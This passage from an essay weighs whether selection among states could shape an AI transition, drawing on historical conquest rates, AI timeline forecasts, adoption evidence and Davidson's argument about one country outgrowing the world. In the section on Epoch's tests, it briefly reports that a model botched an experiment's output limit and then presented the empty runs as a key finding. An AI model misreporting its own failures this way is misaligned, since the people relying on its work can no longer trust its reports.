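He answers that clans often died out but whole cultures rarely did. A clan belongs to a tribe, the tribe to a dialect group, and the dialect group to a people with a common language. Because the island still has more than a thousand languages, few of these peoples can have wiped out another. Mountains and forest kept wars small, and most fighting was between clans that shared a language and probably many of their institutions, so when one Enga clan destroyed another, Enga customs remained about as common as before.

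The death rate in the formula must therefore be that of groups that differ in the trait in question. The same applies to states. When Ibadan destroyed Ijaye in 1862, the number of states fell, but Yoruba war chiefs had ruled both. Likewise, if two states had both automated their armies and one destroyed the other, the war would not make automated armies more common.

Turchin contrasts the highlands with the Eurasian steppe, where few barriers meant a single people could overrun thousands of kilometres. Speakers of Iranian languages dominated the steppe three thousand years ago, and Turkic and Mongolic nomads dominated it in the Middle Ages. Russians spread along its northern edge in the early modern period. Individual conquests could be quick, but these replacements came roughly a thousand years or more apart, even on terrain that was unusually favourable to them.

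### Luck among a few great powers

In the formula, the share of fitter states rises smoothly, which is reasonable for hundreds of clans but misleading for two or three great powers. If there are only two states, one of each kind, and the less fit one is twice as likely to die in any year, it will die first with a probability of two-thirds. In the other third of cases, the fitter state dies first and its arrangement disappears too.

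The fitter kind of state wins much more reliably when there are more states. Suppose there are ten states of each kind, and whenever one dies, a copy of a randomly chosen survivor replaces it. If the weaker kind is still twice as likely to die, the fitter kind wins more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If the weaker kind is only 20 per cent more likely to die, the fitter kind wins 86 per cent of the time with twenty states and 55 per cent with two.

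Great powers have always been few. Waltz's comparison of them with giant firms helps to explain how competition can work without eliminating many states, but with so few cases, one bad general or one lucky alliance can outweigh a real difference in institutions.

Chance matters most when an arrangement is new, because it usually begins in one state. Under the same rules, and with many states in the world, an arrangement that begins in one state has about one chance in eleven of eventually taking over if states without it are 10 per cent more likely to die. If they are twice as likely to die, the chance is still only a half. The times in the table leave out this risky early period because they start when the arrangement already has 10 per cent of states.

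*Individual-based models under various time-scales* (2019) is a mathematical study of competition within and between groups. In its model, selection between groups may depend on rare events inside them, after which a group's descendants grow faster than the rest. In a population of realistic size, such an event may never happen, and if it does, the descendants still take a very long time to spread.

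Readers of the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, have argued about whether selection can explain anything among so few competitors. One doubted that it could in a world of perhaps ten or twenty very influential cultures. Another replied that thermodynamics works even for nineteen molecules or fewer, with a lot more noise. The reply is correct about the average of many trials, but the world will go through an AI transition only once. If two or three states led it, the survivor's arrangements would be weak evidence of what competition favours.

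### When the favoured kind changes

Hanson believes that selection between cultures has become dangerously weak. In *Cultural Network Structure*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he says that healthy cultural evolution requires enough variety among cultures, strong enough selection on them, slow enough drift within them, and an environment that changes slowly enough.

*Our Big Oops*, another post on Overcoming Bias, argues that the world met all four conditions three hundred years ago. It had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which war, famine and disease often destroyed, and the human population took about a thousand years to double. Since then, nation states have merged most of these cultures into a few hundred, and a worldwide elite has made those more alike. Cultures now rarely die, activists keep changing them, and the world economy doubles in less than twenty years. Hanson thinks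 the main selection pressure left is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries to have much effect.

He is concerned with norms such as those about family size, and he goes too far if "monoculture" means that states no longer differ. North and South Korea have had opposite institutions for almost eighty years. But neither has eliminated the other, which supports his point about weak selection. West Germany did absorb East Germany in 1990, after 41 years, but by then the East German government had collapsed and voters there had chosen parties that wanted a quick union.

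Hanson also admits that counting cultures is a crude measure of variety, because people share some habits with their village and others with half the world. He now prefers to track who copies whom, and thinks selection between groups works best where people have many more ties within their group than outside it. By this standard, 195 states might contain only a few independent experiments in how to run an army, for example, if most general staffs study the same few models.

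Two of the four conditions can also conflict. *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity in the Paleolithic* simulates small groups whose tools vary in ways that give no advantage. When groups die out often, the population becomes less diverse and its culture accumulates changes more slowly. So a death rate high enough to finish a takeover in ten years could also destroy most of the alternatives before anyone learned whether they worked.

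The fourth condition is the hardest to meet in an AI transition. In the formula, the log odds of a state having a trait rise by s each year while the trait is an advantage and fall by s each year while it is a handicap. Mass armies had an advantage for perhaps 150 years, from the spread of railways to the arrival of precision weapons. If only states without mass armies had been conquered, elimination at the conquest rates of 1816 to 1945 would have raised the share of states with them from 10 per cent to about a third in that time. Mass armies became common much faster than that, which suggests that they spread mainly through governments adopting them rather than through elimination.

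If AI favours one way of running a state for only ten years, the same death rate raises the share of states run that way from 10 to 10.9 per cent. Even at the death rate of American firms, the share reaches only 23 per cent. If the next generation of AI then makes that way of running a state an equal disadvantage, the share falls back to 10 per cent over the next ten years, even though states have died in both decades.

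But rapid change might raise the death rate of states. Rothman and Petrovskii, in *Relating Rates of Global Change, Evolutionary Adaptation, and Extinction*, model species that die out when they adapt more slowly than their surroundings change. They predict that extinctions follow an S-shaped curve, rising steeply once change passes a certain speed, and they find this pattern in the fossil record when they compare extinctions with disturbances of the carbon cycle. If states behaved the same way, their low death rate since 1945 would be a poor guide to the rate during an AI transition.

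In that case selection would favour states that can reorganise quickly, whatever arrangement they have at the time. The analogy with species is loose, since states mostly die because other states take them over, and a government, unlike a species, can try to save itself by copying a rival. *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) reports that new norms and practices often spread through a whole population in less than a generation.

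## How long might an AI transition last?

Forecasts about AI often give a single date for three separate events: AI becoming able to do the work of the best researchers, companies and governments handing most of their work over to it, and countries rebuilding their industry and armed forces around it. Such events can be decades apart, as they were with electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, and about half by around 1920.

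Competition between states depends on all three dates. A government can act as soon as it believes a forecast about AI research. Differences in growth appear only once firms use the technology. Conquest usually takes longest, because after AI designs a better weapon, a state still has to manufacture it and train an army to use it.

### When could AI match the best researchers?

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that an AI company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI will be better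 than top experts at virtually all tasks, and so able to automate all white-collar work.

Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR thinks that Anthropic, a leading AI company, is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration comes from AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7, which is about 2 to the power of 0.8. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up was below 4 per cent in even the fastest version of their model. When they keep only the runs of the model that reach 1.7 by November 2026, the median date for the superhuman researcher is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations, for example from how much faster Anthropic's staff say AI makes them, give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

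These methods agree partly because several of them rest on the same METR estimate, which is very uncertain. METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up between 1.3 and 3. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of it, its contribution could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4, and at 1.2 much of the reason for the new forecast would disappear.

The group's dates have also moved a lot within one year. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts only slightly, and the large shift came three months later. The original scenario had predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable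 progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent.

OpenAI's measurements of its own research fit a date slightly later than 2027. The company reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it reached its goal of an "automated research intern" in September and is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but it is much less reliable alone. In a second report in November, OpenAI estimated that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that success also varied widely by type of work. Agents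 succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

If the odds of success kept growing as they did between March and October, the agents would complete nine in ten of these tasks by early 2028, close to OpenAI's target date. But two measurements are a weak basis for a trend. A research project also takes months, and OpenAI's researchers still decide what is worth trying during that time. The company expects overall progress to lag behind such figures.

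Judgement of this kind was also the main weakness in tests by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. Epoch gave leading models tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded them as it would an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best two models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment in which it set the output limit for the models it was testing too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

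Three weeks later, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82 per cent, but none of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for a first attempt and miss the most important findings, which are serious faults in a researcher. A superhuman researcher in early 2027 therefore seems unlikely, but late 2027 or 2028 is quite possible because scores rose 17 points between two rounds of testing.

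Epoch's Anson Ho found in February 2026 that AI failed at every task he took from his own job, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade. A range from 2027 to the mid-2030s covers most of these views and allows for a deliberate slowdown or for judgement being harder to automate than code.

### A century of progress in a decade

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), the amount of thinking that AI can do grows more than twentyfold every year, while the number of human researchers grows by only a few per cent. Once AI can replace human researchers, total research effort will therefore grow at closer to AI's rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that the world could make as much technological progress in ten years as it would otherwise have made in a hundred, and that this may begin before 2030.

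The conclusion does not require AI that rapidly improves itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect roughly this acceleration even if companies stop adding computing power and algorithms improve more slowly than now. The conclusion also holds if returns to research effort diminish strongly. If the pace of progress rises only with the square root of effort, a tenfold increase in pace requires a hundredfold increase in effort, which takes about eighteen months at twentyfold yearly growth. If it rises only with the fourth root, effort has to grow ten-thousandfold, which takes about three years.

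The argument is weaker where research depends on slow physical work. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years whoever designs it, and a new telescope takes time to build. Mathematics has no such limit, which is one reason AI could resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 2026. A decade of very fast research might therefore bring a century's progress in software and mathematics but much less in medicine or energy. People would also need time to put the inventions to use.

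### How long would adoption take?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for a slow transition in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades. In their account, a better model has little economic effect until companies have built useful products from it, people have learned when to rely on those products, and organisations have rearranged their work around them. Each step moves at its own speed, and developing models faster does little to speed up the later steps.

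The electrification of factories illustrates the last step. Many owners at first replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else, including the long shafts and belts that carried power to the machines, and they gained little. The big gains came when they gave machines their own motors and laid out the factory to suit the flow of work, which required new buildings, skills and managers.

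Narayanan and Kapoor expect even longer delays where mistakes are dangerous. They describe a tool that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer had reported good results, but an independent study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Doctors and regulators have learned from such failures to ask for evidence from real use, which takes years to collect.

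In late 2025, the two scientists and several members of the AI Futures Project published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could match people in all areas, and that this might not happen before 2030. They also agreed that AI with such abilities would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. The slow view therefore depends on a forecast of AI's abilities as well as on the history of adoption.

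Economic evidence from 2026 suggests that the transition has been slow so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that adoption is growing rapidly but that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. They attribute the recent rise in productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) sees some signs of higher productivity from AI but calls them "debatable and not large".

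Furman's most quoted figure, that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, is weak evidence about adoption. It comes from a simulation in which companies spend an extra 1.3 per cent of GDP on data centres and the computers inside them. About 1 per cent of GDP goes on imported equipment, which adds nothing to domestic output. Including the associated stock market boom raises the effect to 0.6 per cent. Both figures measure the effect of spending on AI, and would be much the same if nobody had yet found a use for it.

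Small effects on productivity may mean that organisations are slow to use AI that could already do the work, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or that AI is not good enough yet, in which case adoption could speed up sharply once it is. Hong and colleagues favour the second explanation. An employee who met 65 per cent of the requirements would have to do the work again, so a model with that score still needs a person to find and correct its mistakes. They dropped one task, making basic charts, from the test because a model could usually do it acceptably at the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work, which required no new construction or laws.

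Tests on paid work suggest that many more tasks are approaching this threshold. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes a real freelance project, such as an architectural drawing or an animation, at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system managed 2.5 per cent of projects when the index first appeared and that Claude Fable 5 later managed 15.8 per cent, though it still failed on more than four-fifths of them. Some other tests overstate how close AI is to the threshold. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that models had equalled industry experts on GDPval, an OpenAI test of realistic job tasks, while their economic effects remained muted.

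Price also slows adoption. In OpenAI's November report, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and few employers would pay that much for an ordinary office worker. But Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. If prices fell at that rate, the same usage would cost about $90 a day after three years.

Both explanations are probably right for different kinds of work. A small research group can start using a better model on the day it comes out. A tax office has no competitor that will take its customers, and the law may require an official to make its decisions. The US Internal Revenue Service still keeps individual taxpayers' records on a system from the 1960s, which it has spent decades trying to replace. Courts, welfare offices and armies have similar reasons to move slowly, although a war can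 override those reasons.

Adoption could plausibly take as little as two or three years once AI can do whole jobs, because companies could give it the same accounts, instructions and deadlines they give remote workers. It could take up to about forty years if organisations have to rebuild themselves as they did for electricity. In either case, government is likely to take longer than private business.

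### How fast could countries rebuild industry and armies?

Companies are already building the data centres quickly. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that the United States will complete 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, at about $41 billion a gigawatt. Together with work on later projects, this would cost 3.6 per cent of GDP a year, a larger share than the country's canals, railways, electrification or highways took. He warns that power, transmission lines and suitable sites now matter as much to the expansion of AI as better models and chips.

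The International Energy Agency expects slower growth. Data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the agency projected in November 2026 that they would use 1,000 by 2030, as Asianet Newsable reported. Delays in grid connections and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip-packaging capacity hold growth back. Earlier in the year, the agency had said these bottlenecks were tightening, in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026).

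Using 1,000 terawatt-hours a year means drawing 114 gigawatts on average. So the agency expects all the world's data centres in 2030 to draw less power than Van Nieuwerburgh's American projects could draw at full load by 2032. The dates differ by two years and data centres rarely run at full load, but the gap suggests that many of the planned projects will be late or will never open. The agency says that plans in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support.

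Data centres are also only a small part of what an AI-run economy would need. Most farming, building, transport and manufacturing would require machines that can do physical work, and there is little sign yet of a rush to build factories to make them. Furman reports that American spending on factory construction fell by 22 per cent over the past year, and that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen as a share of GDP since 2023–24.

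MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could eventually cause an "industrial explosion", in which robots build the factories that make more robots. Its speed would depend on how often the stock of robots doubles. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, and the world has some 3.5 billion workers, so robots would outnumber workers after ten doublings. That would take about eighty years at 2024's growth rate of 9 per cent, twenty years if the stock doubled every two years, and ten if it doubled every year. Today's industrial robots cannot replace workers one for one, so the comparison is crude, but it shows why even an extraordinary boom would last longer than a few years.

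Armed forces are usually slow to replace their equipment. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that major American weapons programmes take almost twelve years on average to deliver a first version, and the weapons then stay in service for decades. War and cheaper designs can make replacement much faster. Ukraine made a few thousand drones in 2022 and more than a million in 2024. An army could also put AI in charge of planning, intelligence and cyberattacks without replacing its existing weapons.

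A leading power might therefore change how it fights within five years, but would probably need ten to twenty years to rebuild most of its industry and heavy weapons. If robots prove difficult to make or electricity grids keep growing slowly, rebuilding could take fifty years.

### Three cases

An AI transition lasts as long as the slowest of these three changes. The following cases start at the end of 2026, when AI still mostly assists people.

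| Length | AI matches the best researchers | AI does most office and government work | Industry and armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2027 | 2029 | Mostly old equipment under AI direction, with many new drones |
| 10 years | About 2029 | About 2033 | Leading powers largely rebuilt by 2036 |
| 30 years | Mid-2030s | About 2050 | Largely rebuilt by the mid-2050s |

The three-year case holds only if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, AI can step into existing jobs, and governments set aside their usual procedures, perhaps because they fear a rival. Even then, people would do most physical work in 2029, so AI would do most of the work overall only if decisions, research and office work count for more than building and farming.

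In the ten-year case, AI research takes a little longer to automate, and businesses adopt AI over several years as it passes the threshold for one task after another. The number of robots and the supply of power then have to grow much faster than they do now, with AI's help. That growth is the hardest part of the case to believe, but the case requires no change in the economy before about 2030 that would contradict the measurements of 2026.

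The transition could take thirty years if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about organisations, if AI's judgement stays weak into the 2030s, or if there is a long international pause in AI development. The thirty-year case still assumes faster change than electricity brought to American factories and homes, because it also includes government and the armed forces.

By the formula for elimination, weaker states would have to disappear quickly in all three cases. For a fitter kind of state to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of states in three years, more than three-quarters of the remaining weaker states would have to disappear each year. Over thirty years, the rate would be about 14 per cent a year, still slightly faster than European rule spread across Africa after 1880.

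## Could one state outgrow the others without eliminating them?

Elimination could shape a short transition only if states began to disappear at an unprecedented rate. Selection can be much faster when states all survive but grow at different rates, because a state can be eliminated only once but its economy can double many times.

The formula for elimination also works for shares of output. Here the odds are one state's output divided by everyone else's, and s is the gap between their growth rates. Suppose a state produces a quarter of world output, roughly the American share at market exchange rates, and grows 30 per cent a year while the others grow 3 per cent. Then s is ln(1.30/1.03), or about 0.23. To reach 90 per cent of world output, the state's odds have to rise 27-fold, from 1/3 to 9. Since ln 27 is about 3.30, this takes some fourteen years, or five if the state's output doubles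 every year.

| Leader's growth per year (others grow 3%) | From 25% to 50% of world output | From 25% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 227 years | 681 years |
| 10% | 17 years | 50 years |
| 18% | 8 years | 24 years |
| 30% | 5 years | 14 years |
| 45% | 3 years | 10 years |
| 100% | 2 years | 5 years |

The possibility that one state could outgrow the others is the best reply to the claim that selection is too slow to matter. Growth of 30 per cent would shift power without conquest, and faster than European rule spread across Africa after 1880, when the selection coefficient s was about 0.13.

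Even without AI, states' shares of world output have changed faster than conquest has eliminated states. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, the European Union's share of world output fell from 27 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 2025. That implies an s of about 0.018, roughly twice the yearly risk of conquest for recognised states before 1945, yet no member lost its independence. Over the same period, China's share rose from about 2 per cent to nearly 20 per cent, by International Monetary Fund figures that adjust for local prices, which implies an s of about 0.05. But China's rise does little to support the expectation that the leader will pull away, because China grew quickly largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had.

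No large economy has ever grown at 30 per cent a year for long. A state with a quarter of world output would have to more than triple its output every year to reach nine-tenths within a three-year transition. It would have to grow by 43 per cent a year over a ten-year transition, and by 15 per cent a year over a thirty-year one.

### Why a lead might widen

Tom Davidson examines whether growth could diverge this far in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He asks whether a country could, through growth alone and without attacking anybody, gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Davidson leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop that country, and he treats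 his conclusions as tentative.

If all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson expects this to break down once AI and robots can do all human work, because a country could then use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. He represents this with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

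Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment equals k times output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Output becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(kY₀). No real economy can produce infinite output, so the equation can only describe the years before land, energy or materials run short.

In a simple model, two countries that don't trade or share technology start with 60 and 40 per cent of their combined output, and each grows at a rate proportional to its own output. If the larger grows 3 per cent in the first year, the smaller grows 2 per cent. The larger country's share reaches 69 per cent after 20 years and 86 per cent after 30, when it is growing 30 per cent a year. After 33 years its share is 98 per cent, although the smaller country's output has almost tripled since the start.

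In a footnote, Davidson reaches the same result by measuring the lead in years. A country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than another's is about fourteen years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 per cent a year. If both follow the same accelerating path, the larger one stays fourteen years ahead. Once economies double every two years, fourteen years is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the other's.

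Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow as one bloc. If America had 25 per cent of world output, it could not outgrow the rest by cutting itself off, because the other 75 per cent could trade among themselves and, by Davidson's equation, would grow three times as fast. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output. It can do without trade with the others, so it can refuse any deal that would end its lead. A country below half can't credibly threaten to stop trading, because its share would then shrink towards zero.

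Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly raise its share of world output from a quarter to more than half. He compares this with Britain, whose share rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If AI multiplied the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce about 73 per cent of the total. By the same calculation, China's share, which he puts at 20 per cent, would rise to two-thirds.

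This comparison is too generous, since more than half of those four centuries came before the Industrial Revolution. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that Britain already produced about 3 per cent of world output in 1700, and that its share took about 170 years to reach its peak of about 9 per cent, around 1870. A threefold rise would take the United States to a ratio of 3:3, or exactly half, just short of what it needs.

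A bloc might start above the threshold. Davidson counts the United States and its allies as already above it, but whether they are depends on how one measures output. Advanced economies produce almost 60 per cent of the world's output at market exchange rates, but only about 40 per cent after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. The adjusted figure is probably the better guide to how much an economy can build.

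Members of such a bloc would also have reason to worry about each other. Davidson imagines a hundred people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the winners could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would have a government to stop it splitting. The second reply is stronger, because American threats over Greenland, a Danish territory, have already given one democratic ally reason to doubt that a shared ideology would hold a bloc together.

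The leader would also have to manage without foreign suppliers. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A country that had more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half afterwards. Recovery would take 37 years at 3 per cent growth but only nineteen months if output doubled every year. He therefore thinks a government might accept the loss, or avoid most of it by withdrawing from trade gradually. But the losses might well be unequal, because a country that runs on AI needs chips more than its rivals do.

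### Would the others copy the leader?

Davidson doubts that one state could outgrow the others mainly because followers can copy the leader. The leader has to discover each new technology, while followers can buy the product and take it apart, or read about it. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph of how the model's performance improved with more computing time. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. When a company sells access to its AI, rivals can also train their own models on the AI's output.

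A government could try to stop this, but it would have to forbid sales that make its own companies rich. Davidson gives the example of an America that leads in AI while most of the world's workers and factories are elsewhere. American companies would compete to sell their AI to German manufacturers, and the AI would show German workers how to build better robots with their existing machines. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. If the American government banned the sales, German firms might buy Chinese AI instead.

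He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks the most likely case is a group of democracies extending today's export controls on AI chips so that they can outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try it.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagreed in the comments on Davidson's post. He had made part of his case years before, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019). He argued that even if AI made research ten or a hundred times faster, people would still leak and spy at about the usual speed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

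In the comments he added that automated research would leak less than human research. Once AI does the work, no person needs to know the secrets, so there is nobody for a foreign agency to recruit. He also thinks it would be easier to prevent leaks from AI systems than from a whole industry of people. Anything a rival copied would probably be obsolete by the time its factories could make it.

Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying as well as invention, and that someone who can study a finished product starts with more clues than its inventor had. He agreed that spying would decline, but thought that companies reveal more by selling and publishing than they lose to spies.

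Kokotajlo and Davidson turned out to be picturing different situations. Kokotajlo had in mind a leader with superhuman AI whose rivals had only human engineers, or AI that was six months older. If the leader's progress ran at a hundred times the normal speed, those six months would equal fifty years of normal progress. Davidson accepted that German firms using the older AI might then be too slow to catch up. But he expected the burst of software progress to end at some point. Rivals would soon afterward have AI about as good as the leader's, perhaps while years of factory-building still remained.

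Most of Kokotajlo's argument depends on that factor of a hundred. METR estimated a factor of about two for Anthropic in 2026, which makes a six-month lead worth one year of ordinary progress. His essay also describes how spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the blueprints for early industrial technology out of England despite laws meant to keep it there, which counts against his argument. Kokotajlo answered that whole economies leak more than AI projects do. That is a good reason to think a laboratory could keep its methods secret, but a country that wants 90 per cent of world output has to use its inventions in thousands of factories, where many more people can see how they work.

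A single company could guard its technology better than a country can, because it could turn down any sale that helped its rivals. Davidson considers a company that acquires $1 trillion of machinery and has nine months before others match its AI. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of physical capital, so the company's machinery would have to double every month to overtake it in that time. He expects machinery to double about once a year soon after AI can do all human work, and at that pace the same growth would take nine years. He thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the world, but finds the possibility surprisingly plausible.

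### Unclaimed resources in space

Davidson's other argument concerns resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would dwarf every economy on the planet. If countries took these resources in proportion to their output, expanding into space would leave their shares of output unchanged, but it could still make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose better technology gave one country 90 per cent of world output for a while. Its rivals would catch up once technology reached its limits, unless the leader had already taken 90 per cent of the solar system's resources.

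The race for resources in space might also favour whoever arrives first, in which case a country with 60 per cent of world output could end up with over 90 per cent of them. Davidson leaves open whether it would. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but governments disagree about whether they may keep what they mine there. Large-scale industry in space would probably come after the AI transition, whether that took three years or ten, so the argument is more about how long a lead would last than how a country would get one.

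### A second Great Divergence?

The White House's Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI could cause another "Great Divergence", the historian Kenneth Pomeranz's term for the way industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest of the world. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the Economic Report of the President, repeated the comparison in April.

According to the Council, private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, although the Chinese public sector spent an estimated $56 billion on it in 2025. The United States had about 74 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, according to data that covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the total.

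The lead in results is much smaller. Seven countries had a model among the world's best 200, and Israel, the last of the seven, was only eleven months behind the United States. The United States accounted for 19 per cent of visits to ChatGPT. Middle-income countries accounted for half of all use of generative AI in 2024, and the poorest for less than 1 per cent. So far, most of the world has been able to use AI without paying to develop it, as we would expect if Davidson's doubt is right.

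The Council also collected forecasts of how much AI will raise output, mostly over about ten years, which range from 1 per cent to 45 per cent. If the United States gained 45 per cent and no other country gained anything, the American share of world output would rise from 25 per cent to about 33 per cent. With the 7 per cent that Goldman Sachs forecasts, it would rise to 26 per cent. The Council thinks the investment boom of early 2025 seems to rule out the lowest forecasts, but the boom, like Furman's figures, reflects spending on AI and not the gains from using it.

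*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible paths to 2030. In the most modest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. If one country grew half a percentage point a year faster than the rest of the world, it would need almost seven centuries to go from a quarter of world output to nine-tenths.

None of these modest figures allow for AI that can do everything people do, which the Council excludes from its analysis. The Council does cite a 2001 model by Robin Hanson in which such AI makes the economy grow 45 per cent a year. A country that grew at that rate while the others stayed at 3 per cent would reach nine-tenths of world output in under ten years. Whether one country could outgrow the others quickly enough to matter therefore depends mainly on whether AI and robots can replace human workers almost completely.

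*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), by the American philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, examines what might happen to poor countries if one state outgrows the others. It starts from the Industrial Revolution. In 1800, income per person was about five times as high in Britain as in Mali. Today it is about 25 times as high, although the new technology did eventually reach Mali.

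Poor countries would probably automate later because automation would save them less money. If a robot costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker, an employer in Seattle who pays that worker $65,000 saves $15,000. An employer in Lilongwe, Malawi, who pays the worker $2,000 loses $48,000. Firms in poor countries also pay more interest on loans, and many have unreliable electricity.

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, sets out the mathematics. He assumes that growth in the leading economies rises from 2 per cent to 18 per cent a year over fifteen years, and that poor countries get the same boost ten years later. Let B be the full boost to growth and D the delay. The delay makes a poor country's income smaller by a factor of:

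e^(BD)

With B at 0.16 and D at 10 years, the factor is 4.95, so after 25 years the poor country has about a fifth of the income it would have had without the delay. The result is very sensitive to both numbers. A five-year delay gives a factor of 2.2, and a twenty-year delay gives a factor of about 25. If AI takes over only half of the work that people do now, growth in the leading economies peaks at 7.7 per cent and the factor for a ten-year delay is 1.8.

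Latham-Proença acknowledges that these inputs have little support. He has no useful estimate of how much work AI will take over, and his central case assumes it will take over all of it. The 18 per cent comes from a theoretical scenario in which people invest 56 per cent of output, about twice the share the world invests now.

His formula and Davidson's footnote both express the idea that a fixed delay leaves a country further behind when growth is faster. Quick copying would therefore prevent most of the divergence. If poor countries' use of AI lagged by only eleven months, as Israel's best model did in 2025, the factor would be about 1.16.

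A change in shares is not always selection for a kind of state. In the model, the delay comes from low wages and expensive capital, so a democracy and a dictatorship with the same wages and interest rates would fall behind equally. The political arrangements of rich countries would gain share mainly because rich countries happen to have them. A rich state that chose to keep people in their jobs for ten years would be a much clearer case of selection, because it would suffer the same fivefold penalty as a result of the arrangement it had chosen.

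This penalty may not last. Coefficient Giving describes a future in which AI's boost to growth fades. Latecomers then keep growing quickly after the leaders slow down, and the gap closes. A state that has lost most of its share of world output can regain it, whereas regaining lost independence usually requires someone else's defeat.

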